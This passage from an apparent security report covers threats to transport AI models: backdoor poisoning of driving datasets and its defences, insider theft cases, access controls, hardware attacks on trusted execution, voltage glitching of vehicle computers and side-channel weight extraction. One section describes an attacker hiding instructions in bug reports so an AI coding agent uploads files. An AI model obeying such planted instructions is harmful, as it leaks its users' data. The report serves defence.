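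Backdoors don't always work. Liu and colleagues altered 10% of a driving dataset so that a model trained on it would begin its answer with a long, irrelevant story or notice whenever the image contained a faint reflection. The aim was to delay decisions rather than change them. The success rate ranged from zero to 46%, depending on the model, the reflection and the text. In one case, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229, which would matter only if the vehicle had to wait for the whole answer before acting.

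Attackers may also need less poisoned data as their methods improve. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports tests on robot-control models, including the OpenVLA model from the membership inference experiments. With 1% of the data altered, the new method produced the attacker's chosen movements 78% of the time, compared with about 16% for the best earlier method. These tests involved robots rather than vehicles.

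### How many images to check

A developer can look for poisoning by reviewing a random sample of the training data. If a share ρ of the images is poisoned, the chance that n random images include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the developer needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ρ)

This comes to about 600 images at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and about 6,000 at 0.05%. At ten seconds an image, one person could review even the larger set in about 17 hours.

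Sampling each supplier's images separately is better still. If all the poison came from one labelling firm that handled 5% of the dataset, an overall rate of 0.5% means that 10% of that firm's images are poisoned. Sampling about 30 of the firm's images would then give the same 95% chance, and at 0.05% overall about 300 would be enough. The developer must know which supplier each image came from, which is one reason to keep signed dataset records. Knowing the source also helps after poisoned images are found, because the developer can set aside everything else from that supplier.

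The weak assumption in this calculation is that the reviewer would recognise a poisoned image. If the reviewer recognises only a share r of them, the formula needs r × ρ in place of ρ. Liao and colleagues gave an AI model 100 of their poisoned images and asked it to pick out anything odd. It spotted 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. At the 3% detection rate, a developer facing a 0.5% poisoning rate would need to review about 20,000 images instead of 600, and could expect to catch three poisoned ones. If the reviewer also wrongly flagged 1% of the clean images, there would be about 200 false alarms as well.

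People may do better than that AI model, but researchers have chosen triggers that belong on a road. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) describes tests with real photographs of traffic cones, footballs and red balloons. A reviewer has no reason to reject a picture for containing a football. In the attack by Parsons and Li, even the labels are correct, so checking them more carefully would not help.

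Han and colleagues also made poisoned images that look normal to a reviewer, with correct labels and no visible trigger. Training programs usually shrink images before using them, and the trigger and the wrong lanes appear only after that step. To catch this, reviewers should look at images in the size and form that the model receives.

Reviewing images one at a time can also miss poisoned data. Each frame of the clips in *BadDreamer* is plausible on its own, so a reviewer would have to watch the sequence to notice the rider disappear. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the movements of several nearby vehicles as the trigger, so a reviewer looking for odd objects would find nothing. The paper tests this attack only in simulation.

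### Testing the defences

Developers can use outlier detection to look for traces of poisoning inside the model. When a model labels a real car as a car, it relies on features such as the car's shape, but when it labels a poisoned example as a car, it may rely on the trigger. The model's internal values therefore often differ between the two. The developer collects these values for all the examples with the same label and looks for a small group that differs from the rest.

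Parsons and Li argue that this method would work poorly against their attack, although they did not test it. Researchers mostly developed the method for models that give one answer per image, while a driving model may find 30 objects in a scene. The trigger affects only a small part of the scene, so the ordinary objects can make its effect hard to detect. Searching the recordings directly for unusually bright clusters of laser points can also flag reflective road signs, which produce similar clusters.

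Liao and colleagues tested three detectors that use a related method, image forensics, which looks for signs that software has edited a picture. One detector caught nearly 60% of the images from an earlier attack that also used mud, but less than 3% of those from their own attack. It did no better on images with the plain white square, which any person would notice at once. Human reviewers and detection programs miss different things, so a developer gets more from using both than from doubling the effort on either.

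Trigger search examines the finished model and does not need the training data. For each possible answer, a program looks for the smallest change that would make the model give that answer whatever the image. In a model without a backdoor, this change is usually large. If a tiny change is enough to make the model answer "speed limit", the program has probably found a backdoor and something close to its trigger.

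This method suits a traffic-sign reader, which chooses from a short list of signs. A lane detector outputs positions, so it isn't clear what the program should search for. Parsons and Li decided against the method for a similar reason, since a 3D detector reports a varying number of boxes and the trigger is a physical object. Searching only images could also miss Wang and colleagues' two-part trigger, because the graffiti has no effect without the question. Han and colleagues report that their lane attack withstood several types of defence.

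Further training on trusted data can leave a backdoor largely intact. When Liao and colleagues trained a poisoned lane detector for 50 more passes on clean images, the attack's success rate fell only from 74% to 64%. Training changes a model to reduce its errors, but the hidden rule causes no errors on clean images because they do not contain the trigger, so training does little to remove it. Starting again from random weights would remove the backdoor, provided that the trusted data really is clean, but the developer would lose everything the model had learned from the rest of the data.

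They also tried pruning, which deletes parts of the model in the hope of removing the backdoor. Removing 50 of the 512 units in one layer made almost no difference. Removing 400 cut the attack's success rate to 16%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 74% to 21%, which would leave the lane detector useless.

A developer can also train several models on separate data and compare them. For example, it could divide its suppliers into five groups and train one model on each group's data. If one supplier is dishonest, only one model should have the backdoor, and the other four will disagree with it when the trigger appears. The developer doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like. It can run all five models on new recordings from the fleet and have a person review the scenes where they disagree.

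The developer has to divide the data by supplier. If the developer splits it at random, each part will contain about the same share of poisoned data, and all five models may learn the same backdoor. A shared component, such as an automatic labelling program or an outside foundation model, could also pass a fault to all five.

Each model also learns from only a fifth of the data, so it sees fewer of the rare events that matter most, and the models will often disagree about difficult scenes even when no data has been poisoned. Liao and colleagues did not test the method, so the case for using it in driving models rests more on reasoning than on evidence. However, it does not require anyone to recognise a trigger, which is where most of the other defences fail.

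### Poisoning through the fleet

Vehicles that send recordings back to the developer let outsiders influence training without breaking into anything. Outsiders can place objects where the vehicles will record them, as in *Mirage*, or stage events on the road. Xu and colleagues describe a design that mainly uploads recordings of unusual events, such as emergency braking, so an attacker who can provoke such events may contribute a disproportionate share of the training data. An owner could also alter recordings on the vehicle's computer. Encrypting the upload wouldn't prevent this, because the owner could alter the recordings before they are encrypted.

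A large dataset gives some protection. In a collection of 10 million clips, 0.5% is 50,000 clips, which is more than a few people with roadside objects are likely to supply. But developers often finish training on a smaller set of rare events. If that set has 20,000 clips, 0.5% is only 100. Parsons and Li, like Chaturvedi and colleagues, varied the share of altered data but not the size of the dataset, so their results do not show whether an attack on a much larger dataset would need the same share.

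A developer can limit the risk from poisoned data by capping how many clips it accepts from any one vehicle, place or week. The cap should be tightest for the small sets of rare events, where each clip has the most influence. However, a cap can also exclude useful clips, since a dangerous junction may legitimately produce many of them.

In federated learning, each vehicle trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the weights. A server then averages the changes from many vehicles to produce the next model. This helps privacy because the recordings stay in the vehicle, but the developer can't review them. A dishonest owner could train on poisoned images or send made-up weight changes.

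Averaging alone is a weak defence. Suppose 1,000 vehicles take part, 999 of them send updates that raise a certain weight by 0.01, and the last sends one that raises it by 10. The average is about 0.02, so one vehicle has doubled the change. If the server caps each update at 0.05, the average returns to almost exactly 0.01. Using the median, or middle value, instead of the average would give exactly 0.01.

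These rules work less well against an attacker who controls many vehicles and keeps each proposed change small. They can also suppress legitimate changes, such as the unusual ones a car sends after a month in heavy snow, which may be the ones the developer most needs. Some systems protect drivers' privacy by showing the server only the combined total, but this prevents the server from detecting a suspicious vehicle.

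*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats to machine learning from incident databases and research papers, and lists the poisoning of federated learning among the dominant techniques. It covers AI in general, so it is weak evidence about how often anyone tries this on vehicles.

The transport attacks described here were all researchers' experiments, and none is a confirmed poisoning of a model in service. Such poisoning may still have happened unnoticed, because a backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no accident to investigate, and a crash caused by one could look like an ordinary perception error. The experiments also concern road vehicles, so they give little direct evidence about models that inspect track or guide ships. Accidental labelling errors are probably much more common than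 deliberate poisoning in any of these fields, and checking each supplier's data separately would help a developer find both.

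## Theft from the developer and control of staff access

Theft, unlike poisoning, leaves the original model unchanged, so the developer may not notice it. The best-documented thefts from self-driving developers involve engineers who had permission to open the files and were about to work for a competitor. The published charges and rulings describe source code, circuit designs and internal documents rather than model weights, though a case at Tesla may be an exception.

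### Waymo and Levandowski

Anthony Levandowski ran the laser sensor team in Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Anthony Scott Levandowski* (2019), alleges that in December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files from a password-protected engineering server and moved them to his own laptop three days later. He also allegedly took at least 20 files from the company's Google Drive. He resigned without notice in January 2016, and Uber bought his new company later that year.

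The 33 counts cover laser circuit designs, calibration instructions, presentations and a planning document. A competitor could have used this material to build a better sensor, but not to run Google's driving model.

Waymo sued Uber in 2017. According to its complaint, the first warning came when a parts supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee into an email containing a drawing of what appeared to be Uber's circuit board. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2017) held that Waymo had supplied a "compelling evidentiary record" that Levandowski left with more than 14,000 confidential files. The companies settled in February 2018, and Waymo's parent received $245 million in Uber shares, according to Gizmodo. Uber maintained that the secrets never reached its servers or its designs, and the settlement did not resolve whether they had.

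In the criminal case, Levandowski admitted downloading thousands of files, but he pleaded guilty to only one count, which concerned a weekly progress update. The US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* reports that he had to pay Waymo $756,499 in restitution. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

### Apple, Tesla and Valeo

US prosecutors have charged three engineers who worked on Apple's now-abandoned car project. One of them, Xiaolang Zhang, told Apple in April 2018 that he planned to join Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker. Apple's security staff found that he had moved 24 gigabytes of data to his wife's laptop, according to Fortune (2022). Cameras had also recorded him taking circuit boards and a server from the laboratory. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and received a 120-day prison sentence, according to Bloomberg Law's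 *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024).

The charges against Weibao Wang are broader. The US Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets* lists six items, including the "entire autonomy source code" and the programs that plan a car's movements. Apple found the downloads when it reviewed its access logs after his last day in April 2018. He had allegedly signed a job offer from a Chinese company's American subsidiary about five months before he left, and kept it from Apple for more than four months. Agents searched his home in June, and he flew to China that night. These allegations have not been proven.

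Laursen (2019), in *Apple Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Car Secrets*, reports that prosecutors also charged Jizhong Chen over files containing manuals and schematics. Chen pleaded not guilty, and his case was still open in February 2024, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024).

In its civil case against Guangzhi Cao, Tesla claimed that he uploaded more than 300,000 files and directories to his personal iCloud account before joining Xpeng, according to Caixin Global's *Tesla Sues Chinese Rival's Employee for Alleged Trade Secret Theft* (2019). TechNode (2020) reports that the copying allegedly went on for nine months, so any monitoring Tesla had did not stop it. Ren reports that Cao admitted copying the source code, apologised and agreed to a token payment in the 2021 settlement. InsideEVs' *Comparison Of Source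 Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP* reports that a neutral comparison found no Tesla code in Xpeng's system.

Cao worked in Tesla's neural network team. Yicai Global's *Tesla, Ex-Staffer Reach Settlement Over Alleged Autopilot Source Code Theft* describes the files as relating to Autopilot, firmware and "the neural network". The last term could mean the code that defines and trains the network, its weights, or both.

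A more recent case is the most useful for designing controls, because the victim described its defences in detail. Valeo, a French parts maker, and Nvidia were both working on a parking system for Mercedes-Benz when Mohammad Moniruzzaman, a Valeo engineer, moved to Nvidia in 2021. Valeo's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2023) lists encrypted hard drives, access cards, need-to-know permissions and USB ports disabled by default. Valeo also blocked staff from sending files from its shared Google Drive folders to anyone outside the company.

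Valeo did not block sharing from each employee's personal folder, because staff needed it for everyday work. According to the complaint, Moniruzzaman packed more than 27,000 files, about 6 gigabytes of source code, into one archive and put it in his personal folder. He then gave his private Google account permission to download it. The system warned him and asked him to confirm. He removed the permission 17 minutes after the download, and Valeo noticed nothing for almost 11 months. On a video call between the two companies, he minimised a presentation and left Valeo's code visible on his shared screen, and a Valeo engineer took a screenshot.

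A German court convicted Moniruzzaman in September 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California separately considered whether Nvidia had benefited, in *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025). The judge noted that nobody disputed the download, but that Nvidia denied the stolen material had ended up in its product and said it had removed all of Moniruzzaman's contributions. She dismissed parts of Valeo's claim and left the rest for a jury. The companies settled that December on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025).

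The main case of 2026 comes from outside transport. In January, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. The files were again designs, not model weights. Ding had uploaded them to a personal cloud account over about a year, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August a judge threw out the seven economic espionage counts, for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the seven for trade-secret theft. He was appealing in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

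A misdirected email and a forgotten screen share exposed thefts by chance, and developers can't rely on such accidents for detection. Court cases cover only thefts that someone noticed, so they can't show how common theft is or whether anyone has taken a driving model's weights. The self-driving thefts also date from 2015 to 2021, when hand-written code probably controlled more of the driving than it does now, so a thief today would have more reason to take the weights.

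### Controlling who can copy a model

Access management begins with an inventory of every copy of the weights, because a developer can't guard a copy it has forgotten. A training program that saves the model every hour for two weeks leaves 336 copies, and the later ones are almost as good as the finished model. Other copies sit on test rigs, in backups and with suppliers. Each inventory entry needs an owner, a hash, a location and a deletion date.

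Every person and every program needs its own account. If five engineers share one, the developer can't tell which of them copied a file. Programs such as the build server also need keys that expire within hours, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless.

Staff should log in with a method that resists phishing. Six-digit phone codes are vulnerable because a fake login page can ask for the password and the code and pass both to the real site within seconds. With a hardware security key, the real site sends a random number, the browser adds the address of the page the person is visiting, and the key signs the two together. A signature made on a fake page contains the wrong address, so the real site rejects it. This protects against criminals who phish for an engineer's login details, but it would not have stopped Levandowski, who had his own.

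Permissions should be temporary. An engineer who needs to investigate a fault requests access to one model for a fixed time, for example eight hours. The system checks that the request matches an open task and withdraws access when the time is up. Valeo limited access to its code to people who worked on it, but an engineer whose permission lasts for years can copy all of it at any point in that period.

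Exporting weights should require two people. One engineer requests the transfer, and someone from another team sees the file's hash, size and destination before approving the transfer. The system then sends the file, so neither person holds a separate copy. Valeo's warning went to the person taking the files for confirmation. An approver from another team can still collude with the engineer or approve requests without reading them. Unread approvals become more likely as the number of requests grows, which is a good reason to keep exports rare.

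Engineers can do most of their work without exporting anything. On a restricted workstation, they can see test results while the weights stay on a server, and they can't use USB drives, private email or personal cloud storage. Someone could still photograph the screen. This is a real danger for a circuit diagram, but photographing weights as text is impractical. At 5,000 characters per screen and two characters per byte, a 4-gigabyte model would take 1.6 million photographs. Filming the screen would be much faster if a program displayed the file as dense video codes, so the workstation should run only approved software.

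Finally, access has to end when a person or supplier leaves, but the copying usually happens earlier. Moniruzzaman took Valeo's code more than four months before he left, and later signed a checklist saying he had returned everything. When an employee resigns, developers should therefore review several months of that person's downloads as well as close the account. One of the charges against Wang concerns a file dated two days after his last day at Apple, which might mean that he still had access, or only that he opened a copy he already had. Supplier accounts are safer if they expire with the contract than if someone has to remember to close them.

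These controls slow people down, and engineers who wait two hours for permission will look for a way round them. The strictest rules are therefore best kept for the weights, the signing keys and the most sensitive recordings, with lighter ones for ordinary code.

### AI agents with credentials

Many engineers now use AI coding agents, which write code, run commands and open files for them. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists harm to systems "due to actions of deployed, autonomous agents" among the possible results of an attack on AI infrastructure.

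An AI coding agent can cause a theft that no employee intended. An attacker could hide an instruction in a bug report or in the documentation of a public software library. An agent that reads the instruction while fixing a fault may follow it, perhaps by uploading a file as "test data". If the agent runs under the engineer's own login, it can reach everything she can, and the theft will be recorded under her name. A security key doesn't prevent this, because she has already logged in.

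An AI agent should have its own identity and a key that gives access to one code repository and expires when the task ends. It should run on an isolated machine that can contact only a short list of addresses. An agent that helps with training needs to use the weights, but it can submit jobs to a training service and receive test scores without opening the weights file. It may request an export of the weights but shouldn't approve one. Two agents also shouldn't count as the two people in a two-person approval rule, since the same hidden instruction could fool both.

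### How much security is enough

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, which rank a developer's defences by the attackers they could probably stop. A developer can use these levels to decide how much protection it needs. The transport examples here are illustrative.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Transport example |
|---|---|---|
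| SL1 | Amateurs | A customer trying leaked passwords |
| SL2 | Professionals taking easy opportunities | A criminal scanning for open cloud storage |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | An engineer leaving for a competitor |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | An agency collecting foreign driving technology |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A long, costly campaign against one developer |

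The self-driving cases belong at SL3, so a developer that has reached only SL2 shouldn't expect to stop the kind of theft that has already happened. The scale suits transport well in that respect.

In other respects it fits badly. Nevo and colleagues wrote it for frontier models, the largest general-purpose systems, whose owners can keep the weights in a few guarded data centres, whereas a carmaker puts a copy in every car. Guarding the student model at headquarters against a foreign intelligence service achieves little if the service can buy a car and extract the model more easily from the on-board computer. Stronger protection makes more sense for the teacher model, which never leaves the developer. The levels also concern theft, but for a tool like the FAA's SMART, an altered model could do more harm than a copied one.

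SL3 is probably a sensible target for most transport developers' teacher models and unreleased weights, with the student model protected about as well at headquarters as it is in the vehicle. A developer whose models interest a foreign state may need SL4, but a small rail operator probably could not afford it.

RAND's later guidance, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, is easier for a small developer to use. For the deployment stage, it pairs each control with the threats it reduces. Role-based permissions and encryption in storage and in transit work for a model of any size. However, the guidance advises developers to keep weights on secure servers and not on local devices, and a driverless car has to store its weights on board. An operator could follow that advice for a congestion-forecasting model, or for a track-inspection model that runs at a depot.

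### How fast a model can leave

Nevo and colleagues also recommend physical limits on the bandwidth between machines that hold weights and the outside world, so that a theft takes long enough for somebody to notice it. The transfer time in seconds is the file's size in bytes, times eight, divided by the speed in bits per second.

| Model size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
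| 4 gigabytes | About 5 minutes | About 9 hours |
| 1 terabyte | About 22 hours | About 93 days |

If the connection is a hundred times slower, stealing the large model takes three months, which gives a security team plenty of time, but a thief can still copy the small model overnight. Limiting outbound traffic therefore protects small models much less, and many transport models have to be small enough to run in a vehicle.

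A developer could set the limit lower. Making a 4-gigabyte theft last 30 days would require a limit of about 12 kilobits a second, slower than a 1990s dial-up modem. For the 1-terabyte model, a limit of about 3 megabits a second would achieve the same delay. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This cuts 4 gigabytes to 1, with some loss of accuracy, and reduces the overnight theft to just over two hours.

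A transport developer also has to send its models to thousands of vehicles with every release, so a large outgoing transfer isn't suspicious in itself. The better control is to limit where files can go. The machines that hold weights should be able to send them only to the release system, which encrypts and signs each model before it leaves. An alarm for any other transfer above, say, 100 megabytes would catch a careless thief, but not one who split the file into smaller pieces. The 6 gigabytes taken from Valeo left through an approved cloud service, and a limit on the company's total traffic might not have caught the transfer.

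### Protecting weights in use

Even with these controls, a server administrator may be able to copy the weights from memory while the model runs. Confidential computing, which *AdaptAV* suggests for vehicle data in the cloud, is meant to prevent this. It runs a whole virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment, roughly as follows.

1. The processor starts the virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip.
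2. The processor produces an attestation, which is signed evidence of what software the machine is running.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the software's hash with a list of approved versions.
4. If both are correct, the key server sends the key that decrypts the weights.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and runs the model. If the work needs a graphics chip, that chip has to pass a similar check first.

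This keeps administrators out of the memory, but anyone who can add a program to the approved list can still get the weights by approving one that writes them to a file. Changes to that list need two people, for the same reason that exports do.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the hardware. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the server's main board. Battering RAM cost about $50 in parts and secretly redirected memory addresses, giving the attackers access to protected data on Intel and AMD servers. WireTap recorded the encrypted traffic to memory. Intel's encryption always produced the same output for the same data at the same address, and the researchers used this repetition to work out the key that signs attestations.

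Those two attacks worked on an older type of memory, DDR4. TEE.fail used equipment costing under $1,000 to extend the approach to DDR5, which newer servers use. Its researchers used stolen keys to make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and could also bypass the checks on Nvidia's graphics chips.

For a developer, the risk is in step 4. An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge the attestation, and the key server will then release the key to the weights. The attacker may not need to enter the developer's data centre, because a signing key from any genuine server could work if the key server accepts all genuine servers. The developer should therefore keep a register of its own machines and have the key server refuse all others.

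These attacks require someone to open a server and fit a device, which rules out most criminals working remotely and an engineer at a desk. Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as outside the scope of their products' protection. In January 2026, the UK government still listed better resistance to side channels, the physical traces of computation that reveal secret values, as a possible research topic. Confidential computing remains useful against a cloud company's remote administrators, but a developer that rents the company's servers must also trust anyone with physical access to them.

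## Copying a model out of a vehicle

The controls at a developer's headquarters don't protect the copy of the model in each vehicle. Model extraction means recovering a model's weights, or building a close copy, without the developer's permission. An attacker can do this by getting past the start-up checks on the vehicle's computer and reading its files, measuring the chip's physical emissions while the model runs, or giving the model inputs and learning from its answers.

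*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) lists autonomous vehicles and drones among the devices most exposed to physical measurement, because people can reach their hardware, which often has little protection against tampering.

### Getting past the start-up checks

Secure boot relies on the processor carrying out every check correctly. Fault injection disturbs the chip so that it skips or corrupts a step. The cheapest method is voltage glitching, in which the attacker drops the supply voltage for a tiny fraction of a second. A signature check ends with an instruction to stop if the signature is wrong, and if the processor skips that instruction, it runs the software anyway. The attacker doesn't have to break any encryption or steal the developer's private key. Most attempts do nothing or crash the chip, but a program can restart it and keep trying for hours.

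Smart-card makers began protecting their chips against such attacks around 2000. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, showed that the Nvidia Tegra X2 was still vulnerable two decades later. Tesla had used this chip in its Autopilot driver-assistance computer, and Mercedes-Benz had used it for infotainment. The researchers tested a Jetson TX2, an Nvidia module for developers, rather than a computer from a car. They needed physical access to the circuit board, some soldering, and equipment they describe as cheap and readily available.

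The chip contained a hidden start-up program that Nvidia used for testing and had disabled in the chips it sold. A well-timed glitch switched the program back on, and it then ran whatever code the researchers sent, without checking a signature. The researchers needed about eight hours of automated attempts to succeed the first time, and could then repeat the glitch in under ten seconds.

Bittner and colleagues recovered the chip's built-in start-up code and the keys that decrypt the next stages of start-up. They did not recover any model weights, and the developer's module they tested would not have held a carmaker's driving model. An attacker could use the same keys to decrypt a carmaker's start-up software and look for further weaknesses. The researchers also warn that a small device hidden on the board could repeat the glitch every time the computer starts, so that altered software keeps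 running. Nvidia confirmed the flaw and said that all its newer Tegra chips have countermeasures. A software update can't easily protect the older ones.

Tesla had switched to other chips by the time that paper appeared. *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, dates the change to 2019, when Tesla introduced Autopilot hardware 3 with two chips of its own design. Cars built before then may still have the Nvidia chip.

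In December 2023, a team from the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) showed that it could also break into Tesla's own design. The team worked without a car, using a circuit board bought from a local scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla’s autopilot mode*. Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with ‘Elon Mode,’ Access Critical Data* puts the cost of the team's tools at about €600.

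Tesla's computer accepts software if its chain of signatures leads back to a root certificate that matches a hash fixed in the chip. The team substituted its own certificate and used a glitch to get past this check, so the computer accepted software that the team had signed. The Chaos Computer Club's summary of their talk says that they could extract any code and user data, along with a key that the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'* adds that they found a video with GPS coordinates that a previous owner had deleted. Crash investigators could use the same kind of access to get recordings they might not otherwise have.

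The team later repeated the attack on hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023. It succeeded roughly every six seconds, with 33 attempts a second and about one success in 206 attempts, although they measured this on only one chip. They had to remove more components from the board than before, but found no new defences against glitching.

It is less certain that an attacker can get the weights this way. Tesla encrypts them separately from the rest of the software, and its server sends the computer an encrypted key for them. One processor on the chip decrypts this key, and the weights are then decrypted inside protected memory, which they never leave. But the decrypted key also sits in the memory of the processor that handles it, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list it among the things an attacker can extract. The chip's root key seems to be safe. The researchers do not report decrypting a model,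 but an attacker who had the key and full control of the computer could also get the encrypted weights, and would then probably have everything needed to decrypt them.

### Unlocking restricted functions

An owner who gets past the start-up checks can also misuse the model without copying it, by switching on functions that the manufacturer has restricted. Earlier in 2023, the TU Berlin team used voltage glitching on the AMD processor in Tesla's infotainment computer. Team member Christian Werling said that the processor "skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code". Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* reports that the method could unlock paid upgrades, including heated rear seats and Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance package.

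The evidence for the seats and for the driving package is not equally strong. The Chaos Computer Club's summary says that the team temporarily activated "paid car features", without naming them. The team's own slides, *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023), list unlocking features, curiosity and replacing the software as reasons to break into a car. Hackread reports that in the later Autopilot attack the team unlocked a hidden "Elon mode" with enhanced capabilities, while The Berliner says only that they confirmed the mode exists.

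Unlocking a heated seat costs the manufacturer a sale, but unlocking a driving function could endanger other people, because the manufacturer may have withheld it from that car for safety or legal reasons. A manufacturer can make such unlocking harder by having its server send the weights only to cars entitled to them, as Tesla's design appears to allow. Someone who changes a setting in the car would then still lack the model. This wouldn't help if the car already needs the same weights for its basic functions.

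### Measuring the chip's emissions

A processor gives off weak electromagnetic signals that vary with the numbers it is working on. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes using these signals to recover a model's weights from Nvidia graphics chips. Encrypting the stored model file does not prevent this.

The attack targets convolution, the main calculation in many image models. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over a picture, and at each position it multiplies every weight by the matching input and adds up the results. The chip can't do all of this in one step, so it keeps a running total, or partial sum:

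s_j = s_{j−1} + w_j · x_j

Here x_j is the current input, w_j is its weight, and s_{j−1} is the total so far. If the attacker knows the total so far and the input, the weight is the only unknown.

The strength of the signal depends partly on how many bits (ones and zeros) change when the chip replaces the old total with the new one. Suppose the total is 4, or 0100 in binary, and the next input is 3. A weight of 1 would make the total 7 (0111), changing two bits, while a weight of 2 would make it 10 (1010), changing three. With an input of 1, the new totals would be 5 (0101) and 6 (0110), each changing only one bit, so that measurement couldn't distinguish the two weights. The attacker therefore measures the signal for many inputs. A program predicts how many bits would change for each input under every possible weight, and the weight whose predictions best match the measurements is probably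 correct. The attacker can then work out the new total and move on to the next weight.

The attack is feasible because it guesses one weight at a time. The researchers searched between −5 and 5, where most trained weights lie, a range that contains about 35,000 different 16-bit numbers. Guessing the nine weights of a small grid in turn requires testing about 320,000 numbers, compared with about 10⁴¹ combinations if all nine were guessed at once.

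The researchers tried this on two Jetson boards, which are small Nvidia computers for robots, cameras and similar devices.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Time to collect measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis time per weight | About 6 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Measurements needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
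| Values recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

Recovering a million 16-bit weights at six minutes each would take about 11 years on one processor. The work is easy to divide, so a thousand processors could finish in about four days. The target network, EfficientNet-B0, has millions of weights, and the researchers recovered less than 1% of them. They thought a full copy would take more computing power than they had, but that a well-funded company or state could make one.

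The researchers also assumed that the attacker can open the device, already knows the model's architecture, and has an identical device to practise on. The attacker must also know the inputs and, for 8-bit weights, be able to choose them. Even then, the later layers of an 8-bit model are difficult to copy because the chip adds four products to the total at once, so the attacker has to guess four weights together. That gives about 4 billion combinations unless the attacker can set three of the matching inputs to zero.

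In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), a group that includes three of the BarraCUDA researchers, suggest that a full copy is harder than the four-day estimate implies. They point out that the earlier tests used a network with random weights instead of trained ones. The tests also used the true values of earlier weights to work out later ones, so mistakes could not build up.

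Qaiss and colleagues simulated the attack with about as much noise as in the BarraCUDA measurements. Under the original conditions, the attack recovered about 86% of the weights tested in the first layer and 76% in the second. On a trained network, with mistakes allowed to build up, it recovered 34% in the first layer and less than 2% in the second. The measurements no longer identify the right weights, so more processors would not fix this.

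Rounding can prevent an attacker from telling two weights apart. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to a total of 8 leaves it at 8. Two weights that would add those amounts therefore produce the same signal. The numbers passing through a trained network also become less varied in its deeper layers, which gives the attacker less to compare.

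An attacker may not need exact weights. In noise-free simulations, 5,000 measurements were enough to make a copy of an eight-layer image classifier that matched the original's 84% accuracy, despite errors in the copy's weights. An 11-layer network needed 20,000 measurements. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough, and the computing had already cost more than $5,000. Even a little noise increased the number of measurements needed for the smallest network about a hundredfold.

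Measuring techniques are also improving. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from Tensor Cores, the specialised units that newer Nvidia chips use for much of their AI work, on a Jetson running a small two-layer network. They also detected a graphics chip's emissions from a metre away, through glass, though this falls far short of copying a whole model at that distance. They add that many developers start from a freely available model and change only a small set of weights, so an attacker would need to recover only that set. This could matter for transport developers that adapt outside models.

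A vehicle computer would probably be a harder target than the Jetson boards in the BarraCUDA tests, where the researchers removed the heatsinks and chose what each board ran. Each of the two main chips in Tesla's hardware 4 has 20 ordinary processor cores, two graphics units and a neural-network processor designed by Tesla, so there is more activity to interfere with the measurements. The attacker would also have to learn how the neural-network processor orders its calculations. The BarraCUDA researchers learned the order for their boards by running networks with known weights on a practice board, but a locked vehicle computer would not run such networks. The attacker might first have to defeat the start-up checks, and could then try to take the key to the weights instead of working the weights out from measurements.

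The difference is smaller for some other vehicles, because Nvidia supplied the Tegra X2 both to carmakers and on Jetson boards. Still, Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from any such device.

### Learning from the model's answers

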